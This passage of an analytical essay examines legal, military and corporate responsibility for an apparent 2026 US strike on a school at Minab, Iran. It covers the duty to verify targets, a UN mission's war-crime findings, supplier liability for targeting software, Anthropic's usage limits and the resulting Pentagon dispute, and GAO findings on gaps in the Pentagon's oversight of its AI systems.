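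Delaware judges reached different results in two cases involving software. In 2021 a judge let shareholders sue Boeing's directors over the 737 Max, an aircraft whose flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that the board had no proper system for monitoring safety. In 2022 another judge dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach its customers. The judge found that poor oversight of cybersecurity was not enough to show bad faith. Neither board had relied on a program's advice, so the cases show how courts treat oversight of dangerous software, but not whether a board may follow a model.

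A company has less protection against claims from its own customers. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800 to a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains that the rule is widely recognised as binding customary law. What is feasible depends on the time and resources available. A good deal of checking was feasible at Minab, because the building could not move, anyone could see it in public satellite images, and the attackers chose when the war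 would start.

American doctrine protects a commander who reasonably and in good faith believed that the target was lawful, even if it was not. But an entry that nobody had properly checked for years is a poor basis for a reasonable belief. A military lawyer also reviews targets at each level of command but, as Just Security points out, that review would not have helped if the lawyer saw only the wrong classification.

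Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) worry in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that fast software will change what counts as reasonable. If commanders routinely approve hundreds of targets a day, a check lasting a few seconds may begin to look normal. Woodcock and Dorsey defend "friction", the delays that give people time to doubt, and add that a faster pace does not excuse anyone from the duty to verify.

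A state can break this rule without anyone committing a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a war crime generally requires intent and knowledge. Just Security argues that even gross negligence would not be enough, and that commanders are unlikely to be liable for their subordinates' mistakes unless the commanders had a clear warning.

It presents Article 92 of American military law, on dereliction of duty, as a more realistic basis for a prosecution. Prosecutors would have to prove that someone had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it, but not that the person meant to hit a school. However, Article 92 covers only uniformed personnel, so it would not apply to a civilian analyst who left the entry unchanged or a political leader who cut the number of reviewers.

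### The UN mission's findings on Minab

On 17 September 2026 a fact-finding mission created by the UN Human Rights Council found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in the Straits Times, quotes the mission's view that American forces struck the school "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) adds that the mission rejected the idea that missiles meant for the neighbouring base had gone astray. The mission concluded that the United States had aimed at the school building and that its recklessness went "beyond mere negligence".

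Reuters also reports that the mission said American forces had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This is hard to reconcile with the account that an old database entry put the school on the list, though both could be true. In either case, the mission says, nobody adequately verified the information.

The mission based its conclusion partly on recklessness, a lower standard of guilt than intent. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had held, in the case of General Stanislav Galić, that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. Lawyers disagree about whether that reasoning applies to other crimes and courts. An article in Lawfare, written during the American inquiry, argued that sufficiently reckless individuals could be guilty of a war crime, but Just Security's reading of the Rome Statute is stricter.

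Even lawyers critical of the United States found fault with the mission's reasoning. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) calls the analysis unconvincing in its title, although its writer has no doubt that American forces committed war crimes during the conflict. Rona thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing (*Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, 2026).

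A major weakness is that the mission describes the United States as aware of the risk, but a criminal court would need to find that a particular person was. The knowledge may have been divided among several people. The analyst who noticed changes at the site in 2019 did not plan the strike, and the officers who planned it apparently never saw the analyst's remark.

Responsibility also depends on which risk a commander has to know about. If 0.5% of the entries on a list of 1,000 targets were wrong (an invented figure), independently of one another, the chance that at least one was wrong would be about 99%. A commander who knew this would be almost certain that the first day's strikes would hit something wrongly listed, but could truthfully call the risk at any particular building small. A prosecutor who had to prove awareness of a substantial risk at the school would probably fail, but would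 have a much better case if awareness of the risk across the whole list were enough. The decision to skip checks covered the whole list, so it would be sensible to judge it by that overall risk.

Some evidence suggests that officials knew about the general risk. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who said in a Sky documentary that internal rules required staff to recheck fully developed targets every three to five years. The analyst said colleagues had repeatedly warned their superiors that records had gone years without review, and that the agency's leaders considered the level of maintenance acceptable. If that is accurate, the leaders knew the database was becoming outdated, though not that it listed a school as a naval facility.

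The United States did not answer the UN mission's requests for information. President Trump had said in June that nobody attacked the school on purpose. Even if that is true, it does not settle whether anyone was reckless. The White House said the UN human rights body had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to The Indian Express' *A UN mission says the US likely committed war crimes in Iran*.

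*Yes, the Minab school case investigation is "complex"* (2026) defends the Pentagon's own inquiry, noting that a general from outside Central Command leads it, which should make it more independent. That is a fair point, but outsiders can't judge the result until the Pentagon publishes it.

A prosecution abroad is unlikely. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, and the United States can veto a referral by the UN Security Council. The American record does not suggest criminal charges at home either. After an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the Pentagon disciplined 16 service members but charged none, saying the attack was unintentional.

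### Why the weapons policy fits poorly

After the strike, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged that no targeting decision be based solely on an automated recommendation. The United States already formally met that standard, because a person approved every target.

American policy on autonomous weapons has the same limitation. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, but weapons that attack only targets selected by a person are generally exempt.

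A program such as Maven only recommends targets, so people were in full control at Minab by the directive's main test. But the quality of a decision-support system depends on how long the officer has to decide, whether the officer can see the age and source of the data, and how often the recommendations are wrong. A policy designed for weapons largely does not cover these factors.

### What suppliers owe

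After the Minab strike, Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data, and its contracts reportedly leave data quality mainly to the government. This arrangement makes some sense, because the intelligence agencies were far better placed than Palantir to find out whether a building was a school. But it also gave Palantir little reason to build a check for old data, which it added only afterwards.

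In the United States, victims of a military error can rarely sue the supplier. Families of the passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the government and the companies that built the Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims, mainly because American law does not allow such claims over combat operations.

In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a helicopter's escape hatch, the Supreme Court set out a more general defence for military suppliers. A supplier is not liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers known to it but not to the government. The duty to warn could matter for targeting software. If a supplier knows that its program doesn't flag old intelligence and that officers expect it to, a clause about data quality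 seems an inadequate warning.

Civilian suppliers are more exposed to liability. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so a person injured by software can claim without proving negligence. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so a customer whose only complaint is a wrongly refused loan cannot claim under it.

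### Anthropic's limits on use

Palantir wanted to limit its responsibility for how customers used its software, whereas Anthropic wanted some say in how the Pentagon used its model, Claude. Anthropic sought assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

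Courts have since disagreed about the government's response. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

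The government has a serious argument. Elected officials answer to voters and courts for how they use force, while a company does not. No commander would want a supplier to be able to disable a tool during a battle. But a supplier may know better than its customer where a model is unreliable, and it can act on that knowledge by limiting how the model is used.

The government's position also affects who is responsible afterwards. Matthias argues that responsibility depends on control, so a supplier that can influence its model after delivery is more responsible than one that can't. If the Pentagon insists on sole control over how it uses a model, it can't fairly pass much of the blame to the supplier when that use goes wrong.

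Neither of Anthropic's limits would clearly have applied at Minab. A system that recommends targets to an officer is not an autonomous weapon, and the school was not in the United States.

### The Pentagon's own oversight

The Pentagon's internal rules matter more if suppliers can't restrict how it uses AI. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a strategy that prioritises speed. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report to Congress published on 14 October 2026, notes that the strategy redefined "responsible AI" to include models free from suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

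The Pentagon's responsible-AI programme is based on six principles from a 2021 memo, including oversight, testing and monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the memo is not a formal instruction, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). A 2022 plan turned the principles into 64 tasks, of which 29 were unfinished in April 2026.

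GAO found that the Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI that month, or 126 for each member of the division's staff. The services and agencies have to apply the responsible AI principles themselves, so the division doesn't have to inspect every use, but it is supposed to provide guidance and help.

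A council that was supposed to coordinate this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four parts of the Pentagon told GAO they had problems in that period that more collaboration could have eased.

GAO also surveyed officials about ten AI projects, including some that identify targets automatically. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, but four said their project's requirements were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Ten projects out of 378 are too few to measure how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. Still, it is worrying when an official doesn't know whether anyone will monitor a targeting system, because Maven's algorithm became less accurate when the weather changed.

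GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a formal charter, with defined duties and a meeting schedule, and address the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. Its officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts while the office was being reorganised.
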